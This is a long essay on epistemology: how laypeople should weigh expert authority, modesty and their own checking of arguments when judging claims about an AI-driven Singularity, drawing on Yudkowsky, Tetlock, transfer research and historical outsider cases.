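Yudkowsky's example is a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and, while it is on, has a 90 per cent chance of making the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not they also know that it is night. The sprinkler screens off the night because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

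He thinks a similar chain connects the truth with what experts believe. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because they have seen those arguments. A layperson who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that a good argument probably exists. A layperson who has the argument no longer needs that inference:

P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

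Yudkowsky admits that nobody can do entirely without authority. A listener who can't follow an argument hears only "impressive noises". An experienced person is also more likely to know of contrary evidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps depend on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability slightly more than himself, even if both said the same thing. But he had also found a small algebra mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and it was still a mistake despite Jaynes's reputation.

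Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely give full technical cases to audiences who can follow them, and that the arguments they do give are often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually trust authority too much when they could partly judge the arguments themselves. He made an exception for global warming, because he thought so many observations bear on it that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to pick the right authority.

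Anyone can follow some parts of a Singularity-type claim, such as I. J. Good's two-step inference. Other parts depend on evidence that few readers could check, such as the measurements needed to tell whether AI research will keep speeding itself up.

### Lord Kelvin and the flying machines

Yudkowsky and Hanson later argued online about AI experts who doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had discussed the idea and reported "overall skepticism", and Hanson asked why Yudkowsky gave this so little weight. Yudkowsky replied that he could see the panel's conclusion but no arguments for it. Until he saw some, he would assume the members had made a snap judgement.

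Yudkowsky compared such experts to Lord Kelvin, the eminent physicist. By his account, Kelvin dismissed flying machines as ridiculous while the Wright brothers were using mathematics. Kelvin's authority came from science, but he used no science when he judged an idea by how absurd it sounded. Yudkowsky conceded that the contrast between himself and the AI experts was less sharp.

Yudkowsky said the same of enthusiasts, arguing that experts who announce that superhuman machines are coming soon and will do no wrong have probably not analysed the question either. He thought people talk nonsense about this subject by default, as he had for years, so everyone had to show their reasoning. If he is right, a Nobel laureate's excitement about the Singularity deserves as little weight as another laureate's scorn until one of them gives reasons. People from other fields can also earn a hearing by giving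 reasons. Yudkowsky said David Chalmers, an outsider, had split the question into parts and analysed them, and so would have earned a serious reply on the parts he analysed even if he had disagreed.

The Kelvin example is persuasive partly because readers already know he was wrong. Experts have also dismissed many ideas that really were absurd, and people at the time may not be able to tell which dismissals are mistaken. Yudkowsky's assumption about the panel was also a guess. A short report that lists no arguments is weak evidence that nobody made any, and he respected at least one panel member, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz.

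Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky consider what neutral observers would think if they could see only each side's credentials and the effort each had made. If they would be much less confident than he was, he had to explain what he knew that they didn't. Hanson added that Yudkowsky had neither published his main arguments in a compact form in a standard journal nor asked the panel's members for theirs. This criticism is fair, because people who want others to judge an argument on its merits have to put it where those others will read it.

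### The case for modesty

The philosopher Nick Beckstead (*Common sense as a prior*) and Gregory Lewis (*In defence of epistemic modesty*, 2017) argue for relying much more on what other people think. Lewis, who was researching catastrophic biological risks at the time, takes the stronger position. He thinks that on almost any question, your own conviction should count no more than that of any other equally capable person.

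Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks the chance is 40 per cent. A stranger who knew only this would average their estimates and say 60 per cent. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because neither has any more reason than the stranger to think Adam is the one who is right. If Adam then moves back towards 80 because the leaves look convincing to him, he counts the leaves twice, since they were already the reason for his original estimate.

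Lewis thinks someone who knows far less than another person should adopt that person's view rather than compromise, just as someone with a sundial should accept the time from someone with an atomic clock. He warns against "silver bullet" arguments, which seem to a beginner to settle a question that still divides the experts. A student in a first economics course may learn an apparently decisive argument against the minimum wage. Yet a poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly split on whether a minimum wage reduces employment. All of them surely knew the student's argument, so they probably knew other things that the student didn't.

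Good's inference could be a silver bullet of this kind. However, Lewis's reply assumes that the experts have heard the argument. Most of the people who answered Field's survey, for example, did not know what instrumental convergence was. If experts have never heard an argument, their disagreement is much weaker evidence against it.

Lewis asks people who distrust the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that experts have a poor record isn't enough, because the critic may have a worse one, or none. AI researchers have predicted AI badly, but that gives readers no reason to trust their own predictions.

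Beckstead advises believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. Beckstead leaves more room for argument than Lewis does, because you can disagree with what these people currently think as long as your evidence would change their minds. Beckstead recommends testing this by trying to persuade them, which is harder than winning a debate. If the world's cleverest creationist debated an ordinary high school student, the student would lose, but should hardly change their mind about evolution. Somebody else could have beaten the creationist, and the student's failure to find an answer is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

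He also pays more attention to people's conclusions than to the reasons they give. In Java, villagers treated children with poor night vision by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Visiting researchers couldn't see how this worked until they noticed that the villagers then fed the children the rest of the liver, which is rich in vitamin A. The treatment worked, although the explanation was wrong. But the villagers could see whether children recovered, and nobody has had similar feedback about the Singularity, so we have less basis for expecting that there is a good reason behind an expert's bad argument about it.

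Some of Beckstead's signs of trustworthiness are general, such as academic success and respected scientific achievements. A famous physicist's opinion of AI would therefore count for something, but only as one opinion in a very large group. Beckstead warns against moving far towards an unusual view just because one very intelligent person holds it.

### Problems with modesty

A modest person first has to decide which group to trust. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s wondering whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Explosives experts would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, would have said yes. Similarly, astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed on how much acceleration space travel needed, but the astronomers were not experts on whether anyone could produce it.

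To choose correctly, you would have to recognise that the first question was mainly about physics and the second about engines. Lewis admits that this comes close to judging the arguments. This is a serious difficulty for Singularity-type claims, because people disagree about whether the main question concerns algorithms, economic growth or something else. Lewis suggests checking whether people in one group change their minds after talking to the other, or what a third group decided after hearing from both. If neither helps, he advises having little confidence in any answer.

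Modesty also seems to undermine itself. Lewis reports that only a minority of specialists accept views like his, so a modest person apparently ought to abandon modesty. He exempts modesty from its own rule and admits that this is inelegant. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, argues that a person can rationally keep forming beliefs modestly while doubting that modesty is the correct theory. This position is awkward, but it gives laypeople no further reason to trust their own judgement of AI.

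Lewis accepts that confident outsiders are sometimes right, but thinks their bold claims fail more often than they succeed. In a discussion under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, he described the record of the "rationalist" community, which formed around Yudkowsky's writings, as "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". He didn't think one success could justify trusting them generally. The concession matters here, though, because AI is the subject on which they were asking people to listen.

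### Is it responsible to think for oneself?

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, the philosopher Huemer (2005) compares three ways of handling a controversial question: accepting what the experts say, weighing the evidence yourself, or giving up on finding the answer. He argues that weighing the evidence, which teachers of critical thinking usually recommend, is usually worse than the other two.

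Some philosophers have replied that trusting authorities sensibly already requires critical thinking, since people have to work out which ones to believe and when. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for how reliably it leads to true beliefs, when it also helps people form an identity as critical thinkers. This may be a good reason to teach critical thinking in schools, but it is less useful for judging whether an intelligence explosion is likely, because a person can develop an admirable character and still get the answer wrong.

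Huemer's first option is unusually hard to apply to the Singularity, because there is no agreed group of experts on the whole claim. Most people can take his third option, since they don't need an opinion on the subject, but a minister deciding whether to regulate AI research can't avoid the question so easily.

### A worked example of imperfect checking

Most readers can partly check an argument and combine the result with an expert's opinion. Yudkowsky instead imagines a listener who can follow everything, and Huemer compares thinking for yourself with trusting others as if people had to choose one.

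Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layperson reads an argument for an intelligence explosion and starts at even odds that it is sound. The layperson accepts 90 per cent of sound arguments but also 60 per cent of unsound ones. Out of 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments, the layperson would accept 90 and 60, so an accepted argument has a 60 per cent chance of being sound (90 in 150). An expert also accepts 90 per cent of sound arguments but only 20 per cent of unsound ones, so an argument the expert accepts has an 82 per cent chance of being sound (90 in 110).

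If the two checks make their mistakes independently, 81 of the sound arguments (90 per cent of 90) and 12 of the unsound ones (20 per cent of 60) would pass both. That gives 81 in 93, or 87 per cent. The same method gives the mixed results:

| Layperson's check | Expert's check | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Not known | 60% |
| Not known | Pass | 82% |
| Pass | Pass | 87% |
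| Fail | Pass | 53% |
| Pass | Fail | 16% |

The expert's opinion still matters to a layperson who has read the argument and found it convincing, since it raises the figure from 60 to 87 per cent or lowers it to 16. Argument fully screens off authority only for someone whose check would pass every sound argument and no unsound one. The layperson's own check also matters, moving the figure from 82 per cent up to 87 or down to 53.

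The expert here is someone good at checking this particular argument. A laureate from another field might be no better at it than the layperson. If both had the layperson's error rates and erred independently, two passes would give only 69 per cent.

The result also depends on the checks being independent. If the same flaws deceived both people, so that the layperson accepted every argument the expert accepted, the layperson's approval would leave the figure at 82 per cent. Laypeople may also overestimate how well they can check an argument. A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay 17 years later pointed out that popular cranks often explain themselves better than experts do, and that their audiences wrongly think they can follow the technical arguments. If the layperson accepted unsound arguments 85 per cent of the time, their approval would raise a 50 per cent chance that an argument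 is sound to only 51 per cent.

Christensen describes a more extreme case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A man in a sealed chamber does a calculation and feels sure of the answer. Experimenters then tell him that the air contains too little oxygen for people to think properly, even if they feel clear-headed. He has the whole argument in front of him, but he should still lose confidence in it, because he has learned that he can't reliably check it.

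Readers who check an argument carefully can still miss what it leaves out. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to "fast take-off", the idea that AI would go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the early 2000s, supporters of this idea had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments. When other writers later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of people became much more sympathetic to that view. A reader in 2005 could have checked the case for a fast take-off, found no mistake, and still been too confident in it.

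### Opinions without reasons

A layperson can't check anything if the expert gives only a conclusion. In *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, Boyd (2023) calls expert opinions "black-box expertise" when outsiders can't examine the evidence, method or reasoning behind them. One of his examples is an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy. Dozens of news outlets repeated it. McKinsey said it had used a "proprietary database" and the experience of more than 100 experts, whom it did not name.

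Boyd also mentions the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who spoke of perhaps a "50/50 chance of catastrophe" soon after AI reaches human level. Boyd accepts Christiano's credentials but complains that he didn't explain why he chose that number. A missing explanation isn't always the expert's fault, though, because someone who quotes a probability may leave out the expert's reasons.

Boyd, a philosopher, agrees that it is usually rational to take an expert's word without examining the evidence, but he objects that black boxes make it harder to tell who the experts are. Laypeople look at credentials, but also at whether people can give reasons and respond to criticism. An unexplained number removes those clues, so it looks much like an opinion from an epistemic trespasser. Boyd's example of a trespasser is James Cameron, who directed the first *Terminator* film and told an interviewer that he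 had warned everyone in 1984.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, show how much outsiders can do with an argument. They took three objections that critics had made mostly in interviews, articles and social media posts, and rewrote them as numbered premises. The premises of one, the "Distraction Argument", are that talk about AI causing human extinction has effects such as encouraging investment in AI and letting technology executives dominate the debate, and that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI already does. The conclusion is that such talk is a distraction.

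Swoboda and colleagues wrote down the premises, which let them test each one. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. They add that more investment might also pay for work on present harms. Many academics, politicians and others signed the same public statement about extinction as the executives.

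Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so a critic might suspect the paper of bias. But the critic can look for evidence that talk of extinction increased investment without first deciding whether the paper is biased. If Swoboda and colleagues had only announced that they gave the Distraction Argument a 20 per cent chance of being right, critics could have done little except question their motives. A published argument also lets readers accept one premise and reject another.

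### When each side is right

How much a reader should rely on an author's reputation depends on which part of the claim they are considering. Anyone patient enough can check whether Chalmers's conclusion follows from his premises, and his reputation hardly matters once they have. Someone reading the economists' model of AI research can redo the multiplication but can't find out whether engineers became four times as productive, so they need to know who measured it and how. A reader with no training in biology has to rely almost entirely on the biologist who says that one step in making a weapon is especially difficult.

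Lewis and Beckstead are therefore right about most of what most people will believe about AI, as long as the authorities those people trust have considered the question. If the authorities haven't, their eminence is little help, and Yudkowsky is right to want their reasons first. He is also right that public figures owe their audience an explanation. Experts with good reasons lose nothing by explaining them, and other experts can then find mistakes that laypeople would miss.

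People who study the subject themselves have a further reason to work through the arguments, because if everyone deferred, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong. Lewis suggests keeping two probabilities, one based only on your own assessment and one that also takes account of what others think. He recommends acting on the second but publishing the first. Suppose Adam's own figure is 80 per cent, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are each 40. The average is 53. If Beatrice instead reports 60 because she has adjusted her figure out of respect for Adam, the average rises to 60, and Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. A survey that asks AI researchers for a probability without specifying which kind will collect a mixture of the two.

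## Whether good judgement carries over from one field to another

Beckstead would give a famous physicist's opinion of AI some weight, because he treats success in science as a sign of good judgement in general. People who want experts to keep to their own field expect that judgement to fail outside it. The dispute is partly factual, and psychologists have studied whether judgement carries over, but they have not tested Nobel laureates on AI. The nearest evidence comes from studies of political forecasters, biologists, and children learning chess.

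### Tetlock's forecasters inside and outside their speciality

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years on the largest study, which he published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work involved forecasting politics or economics. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports that he asked them questions both inside and outside their own areas. A typical question asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and the forecaster divided ten points among the three outcomes. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the total at about 28,000 predictions.

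Tetlock scored forecasters on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Someone who gives every outcome its long-run average frequency will be well calibrated but can't tell one case from another.

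The specialists typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. According to LeCompte's summary of the book *Expert Political Judgment*, they did about as well as professionals forecasting outside their speciality. Both groups barely beat random guessing. But they did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, as Jason Collins points out in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge beyond about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist* doesn't improve forecasts. They describe the predictive value of doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes as "disconcertingly close to zero".

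The outsiders did no worse than the specialists because the specialists did badly. This result therefore gives little reason to believe either group, even though a physicist could cite it to justify speaking about AI.

Experience, education and access to secret information made no significant difference to accuracy, and the better-known experts did slightly worse. How people thought mattered more. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big theory and are very confident. Foxes combine many small ideas, doubt grand theories and say "however" a lot. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives their scores on a scale where higher is better and the average expert is at zero. The best statistical models scored 0.07, foxes 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025.

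Foxes forecast better inside their speciality than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside it. A likely explanation is that hedgehogs who know more about a subject have more material for defending their theory. After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their minds by only 19 per cent as much as probability theory required, compared with 59 per cent for foxes. Hedgehogs made their worst forecasts over the long term, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted a talk by Tetlock.

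LeCompte also reports that the people who forecast best in their own area tended to forecast best outside it. This is the study's most direct evidence that judgement carries over, but this ability had little to do with eminence. Someone deciding which of two physicists to trust on AI would learn more from how each handles contrary evidence than from their prizes.

Some hedgehogs protested that they understood the long-run direction of history even if they got particular events wrong. Tetlock replied that different hedgehogs saw history heading in opposite directions, so most of them had to be mistaken. The same reply works against people who are certain that the Singularity is or isn't coming, if they offer only a long-run trend.

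Foxes have their own weakness, which is that they tend to give too much probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them estimate the probabilities of many detailed ways in which it might break up or hold together. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and among foxes it was 2.09. Each story seemed plausible when they considered it separately. Singularity-type claims often come as detailed stories, so an open-minded outsider who has just read several of them may overestimate how likely a Singularity is.

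The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a post for Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had avoided questions experts would find stupid, so the specialists had no chance to show what they knew about settled matters. In his view, the study shows only that experts are overconfident about controversial questions. Robin Hanson replied that this was a fine hypothesis and he hoped someone would test it. If Caplan is right, AI researchers could still deserve trust about how current systems work. But the date of the Singularity is the kind of question on which Tetlock's specialists did badly.

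### Does status predict accuracy?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether the most respected experts are the most accurate, at least within their own field. They studied 123 people who worked in medicine, ecology, and animal and plant health. In each of six workshops, the participants briefly introduced themselves, then rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each to answer questions about their subject. They then answered between five and ten factual questions, discussed their answers as a group and answered again.

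The participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even in groups where most people had just met. But these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and none of the correlations between ratings and accuracy was statistically significant. They ranged from 0.39 in favour of the highly rated people to 0.22 against them in the first round, and from 0.47 in favour to 0.12 against after discussion.

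Burgman and colleagues conclude that status doesn't identify the most accurate experts. But each group had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant. In nine of the twelve correlations, highly rated people tended to be more accurate. The average correlation, with larger groups weighted more heavily, was about 0.18 in each round, which would mean that status accounted for about 3 per cent of the differences in accuracy. So status may help a little, but much less than the participants expected. After discussion, a group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as that of its most respected member.

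*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of the Great Barrier Reef, similarly found that the professors and doctors among its 76 participants were no more accurate than the others. But participants who had published at least one paper or technical report seemed better calibrated than those who had not.

Both studies asked people about their own subjects, and Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their field better than laypeople do. The results therefore don't show that laypeople are as accurate as experts. They do weaken the case for trusting someone about AI because they are famous, since a reputation that predicts so little about accuracy in biology is unlikely to predict much about accuracy in AI.

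### What part of a skill is general

Psychologists call it near transfer when a skill helps with a closely related task, such as driving a different car. They call it far transfer when the skill helps with a loosely related task, as it would if learning Latin improved someone's mathematical reasoning. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that a skill transfers to the extent that the two tasks share elements, which would make far transfer rare.

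Sala and Gobet (2017) explain in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* why chess is a good example. A chess master recognises tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, knowledge that is useless away from the board. Yet chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of general mental ability. Either chess makes people cleverer, or clever people are more likely to take it up and do well.

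Sala and Gobet combined experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), to see whether the training helped with other subjects. On average, the trained children did better in other subjects by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for memory training. But many of the experiments compared them with children who did nothing special. When the comparison group also had a new activity, the benefit fell to 0.03 for music and 0.05 for memory training. Only one chess study made such a comparison. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks (near transfer), by more than 0.4 standard deviations.

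Music may be an exception. Bigand and Tillmann (2022), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the data from a later paper by Sala and Gobet and found that music training had a benefit of 0.23 standard deviations. They also say that reviews of chess, video games and brain training have found no far transfer, meaning no improvement in unrelated skills.

These experiments mostly involved children who trained for a limited time, not scientists with decades of practice. Still, they suggest why a brilliant physicist may seem brilliant about everything. The physicist was probably very able before studying physics and brings that ability to any subject, but knowledge of physics helps only where the other subject shares elements with it. Training a neural network involves a lot of mathematics that physicists use every day, so a physicist can learn that part of AI quickly. Predicting how employers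 will respond to AI involves very little of that mathematics. As Ballantyne and Dunning put it, trespassers are less likely to transfer their skills successfully the further they stray from home. AI researchers are also an unusually able group, so general ability gives the physicist no obvious advantage over them.

### The certainty trough

Confidence may also change with distance from a field. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the people who built and used guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew which tests had been hard to interpret. Officials who supported the missiles but hadn't produced the figures were much surer of them. People who opposed the missiles, or who favoured a rival weapon such as the bomber, doubted the figures most. Uncertainty was therefore lowest at a middle distance from the work, and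 MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, named the pattern after that dip.

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied gravitational wave physicists, described the first half of the curve as "distance lends enchantment". Scientists who carry out an experiment remember the equipment that worked only at the third attempt and the argument over which readings to discard. The published paper leaves out most of this, and a textbook nearly all of it, so a scientist in another department sees a cleaner result than the people who obtained it did.

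Suppose an AI company announces that its model completed 80 per cent of a set of programming tasks. The people who ran the test may know that some tasks were marked wrongly and that a small change in the instructions moved the score by ten points. An economist who uses the 80 per cent figure in a model of economic growth probably doesn't know either. Negative results can be misused in the same way. Researchers who report that a model fails at some kind of reasoning may suspect that it would have succeeded with a different prompt, but a philosopher who cites their paper as proof that machines can't reason doesn't share that suspicion.

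If the certainty trough holds, scientists in neighbouring fields would often be surer about AI than the people who build it, whether they accept the field's claims or dismiss them. Scientists committed to a rival theory of intelligence would doubt AI results more than the builders do. AI researchers would likewise be too sure about subjects they know only from a middle distance, as Hinton was about radiology.

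MacKenzie presented his curve as a schematic, not as measurements, and it mixes distance with loyalty. People who work for AI companies also have financial reasons to sound certain in public, even if they have private doubts. Experts are not always more doubtful about their own field. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, scientists estimated the probability that other laboratories would be able to repeat published experiments. Their estimate was 75 per cent or more in 63 per cent of forecasts about their own speciality, compared with 51 per cent of their other forecasts.

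They also did slightly worse in their own speciality, with an average Brier score of 0.61 compared with 0.52 elsewhere, though the difference could be due to chance. Lower scores are better, and a person who always said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The result seems to count against MacKenzie, but most of the forecasters had not done the experiments themselves. They may have been in the trough, close enough to the work to trust it without knowing its faults.

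### Kelvin, Hoyle, Wegener and Alvarez

People who argue about out-of-field experts usually turn to history. Lord Kelvin, besides dismissing flying machines, tried to settle the age of the Earth. In the 1860s geologists and Charles Darwin assumed that it was immensely old. Kelvin treated the Earth as a solid ball that had started hot and was slowly cooling. The longer it had cooled, the more gently the temperature should rise as one goes down a mine:

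age = (starting temperature)² ÷ (π × rate at which heat spreads through rock × (temperature rise per foot)²)

Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age by calculating how long it had been cooling. He used a starting temperature of 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit, a heat-spreading rate of 400 square feet a year and a temperature rise of one degree for every 50 feet of depth. That gives 49,000,000 ÷ (3.14 × 400 × 0.0004), or about 98 million years. He allowed for anything from 20 to 400 million years, and later narrowed the range to between 20 and 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

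Kelvin's mathematics was correct, but he wrongly assumed that heat moves through the deep Earth only as it moves through solid rock near the surface. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry, an engineer, showed that if heat travelled more easily in the interior, the Earth could be billions of years old. Including radioactivity, which nobody knew about when Kelvin began, would hardly have changed his estimate for a solid Earth, though many accounts attribute his error to its omission.

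The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who helped explain how stars make the chemical elements, made a similar mistake about life. He and Chandra Wickramasinghe estimated the chance of getting one working enzyme at random as 1 in 10²⁰. A living thing needs about 2,000 enzymes, so they put the chance of getting them all at 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. The multiplication is right, but biologists don't think enzymes formed complete in a single random step. Suppose a chain has 20 places, each with 20 possible units. Guessing the whole chain at once would take about 10²⁶ attempts on average, while guessing one place at a time and keeping each success would take about 400. Evolution has no fixed target, but it does keep partial successes, which Hoyle's calculation left out.

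Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to coastlines that fitted together and to matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when surveys of the sea floor showed that it was spreading. Wegener was wrong about important details, including the forces that moved the continents. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak, but wrongly concluded that continents don't move.

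Luis Alvarez had won a Nobel Prize for particle physics before he worked on the extinction of the dinosaurs. With his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, he measured the iridium in a thin layer of clay dating from the extinction. Iridium is a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Clay from Italy contained about 30 times the normal amount, and in 1980 the four proposed that an asteroid roughly ten kilometres wide had struck the Earth. Geologists later identified a crater of the right age in Mexico.

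Kelvin and Hoyle each used a calculation to overrule another field's evidence, and each calculation depended on an assumption about that field's subject. Alvarez added a measurement that the other field lacked, and he had a geologist on his team. This difference is worth remembering when a physicist or mathematician claims to have proved that machines can or can't surpass us. But these are very few cases, and Perry, who corrected Kelvin, also came from outside geology.

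Nobody can work out from such stories how often outsiders are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 eminent people make bold claims about other fields and 50 are correct. Historians remember half of the successes, because they changed a science, and 2 per cent of the 950 failures, because the people were famous or did harm, as Pauling did. The history books then contain 25 successes and 19 failures, and a reader would think that outsiders are right 57 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 5 per cent. If historians preferred cautionary tales, the reader's estimate would be too low instead. To find the real rate, someone would have to list the claims before knowing how they turned out, including those that everyone has since forgotten.

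### What an outsider brings and what an outsider lacks

The ability to reason logically is the most likely to carry over. If an argument moves from "machines will get better" to "machines will get better ever faster", an outsider can see that the second statement doesn't follow. But checking the logic doesn't reveal a false premise. Kelvin's argument was valid, and another physicist who checked only the steps would have approved it.

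Statistical skill probably carries over too, because many fields use the same methods. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people judged whether published findings would hold up when others repeated the work. Accuracy correlated moderately with numerical skill and with self-reported knowledge of statistics, but had no detectable relationship with education, publications or experience. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say when a claim lay outside their expertise. These results are exploratory and need confirmation. In a similar study, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, beginners and experienced participants both did better than chance on most measures, but their predictions correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for the experienced group).

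Calibration seems to carry over partly from one field to another, and to be partly teachable. Tetlock's later research team, the Good Judgment Project, gave some volunteers an hour of training in probability and common biases. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a claim that the project's forecasters beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25 or 30 per cent, although the analysts had classified information. But good calibration doesn't replace knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters did worse than specialists at predicting results on AI benchmarks.

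Knowledge of what people have already tried does not carry over. An outsider might suggest that an AI system could improve without limit by writing its own training material. Someone who has worked on this will know which versions failed and whether the cause was a basic obstacle or a lack of computing power. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so the outsider can't learn this by reading. Outsiders also struggle to tell which published results are fragile, although the cancer researchers' forecasts suggest that insiders are worse at this than they think.

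An outsider can refute an argument for the Singularity by finding one faulty step. To endorse the argument, however, an outsider has to know that it leaves out nothing important, and that requires the knowledge outsiders are least likely to have.

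## Agreeing with a claim and backing a research programme

An outsider who cannot tell whether an argument for the Singularity leaves out something important may still think that somebody should look into it. Endorsing the research takes much less knowledge than endorsing the claim. Organisations that list their eminent supporters rarely make clear which of the two those supporters have endorsed.

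### What an endorsement can cover

A public statement of support may cover any of six things:

| What the speaker supports | What the speaker needs to know |
|---|---|
| The question deserves study | That a lot is at stake and nobody has a good reason to dismiss it |
| The event is possible | That no law of nature or logic rules it out |
| The event is likely | What stands in its way, and whether people can overcome it |
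| The event is near | How much work remains and how fast it is going |
| This line of research would help | How future AI systems will work, and whether the research applies to them |
| This organisation can do it | Who works there, what they have achieved, and who else could do the job |

These six form a ladder, because the higher rungs generally require more knowledge. A person can accept one rung without accepting the next. Scott Aaronson thought the Singularity was possible and worth some people's time, but he expected it to take centuries. A person can also accept a higher rung without accepting a lower one. Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, wrote that he no longer found the central argument of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling, but he still considered AI safety a high-priority field of research.

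A person who is more worried about AI may still have less reason to donate. In an invented example, Anna sees a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, a 10 per cent chance that a certain line of research could prevent it, and a 5 per cent chance that the charity asking for her money could carry out the research. Ben's figures are 2, 50 and 30 per cent. The chance that the charity averts a catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001 for Anna and 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.003 for Ben. Ben therefore has three times as much reason to give, even though he thinks a catastrophe is only a tenth as likely as Anna does.

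Some supporters of the Singularity Institute tried to avoid the last two rungs by arguing that human extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of preventing it justified a donation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, rejected this in a 2010 discussion with readers. He complained that such arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the project and the people running it.

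Nick Beckstead replied that small chances can be worth taking. A voter in an American swing state may have only a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but voting is still reasonable. He also thought people can set a lower limit on a probability they can't estimate. He didn't know how likely the copper market was to boom in 30 years, but he was confident the chance was at least 1 in 1,000.

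Karnofsky answered that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no idea how likely the Institute was to succeed, and couldn't name even a minimum for the chance. He called the argument a case of "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone demands your money and promises an enormous benefit that you have no real grounds to expect. Staff at the Institute told him they didn't rely on the argument either.

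### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Scientists often work on theories they don't believe. In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, and scientists should accept the one that has solved the most problems. Pursuing a theory means spending time developing it, and scientists may reasonably pursue one that has solved fewer problems but is solving new ones faster than its rivals.

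Galileo's physics was in this position in the early seventeenth century. Aristotle's followers could explain far more, but Galileo's approach was making quick progress on falling bodies and the motion of the planets. A cautious person could have kept accepting the old physics while working on the new. Laudan thought this explained how new theories survive long enough to become acceptable.

His test is hard to apply to a new programme, because solving a second problem doubles its total. It still separates two opinions that people tend to merge. A computer scientist could think an intelligence explosion improbable and still find the mathematics of self-improving programs worth a few years' work. If that scientist joined the Singularity Institute, readers would probably assume he or she expected the Singularity.

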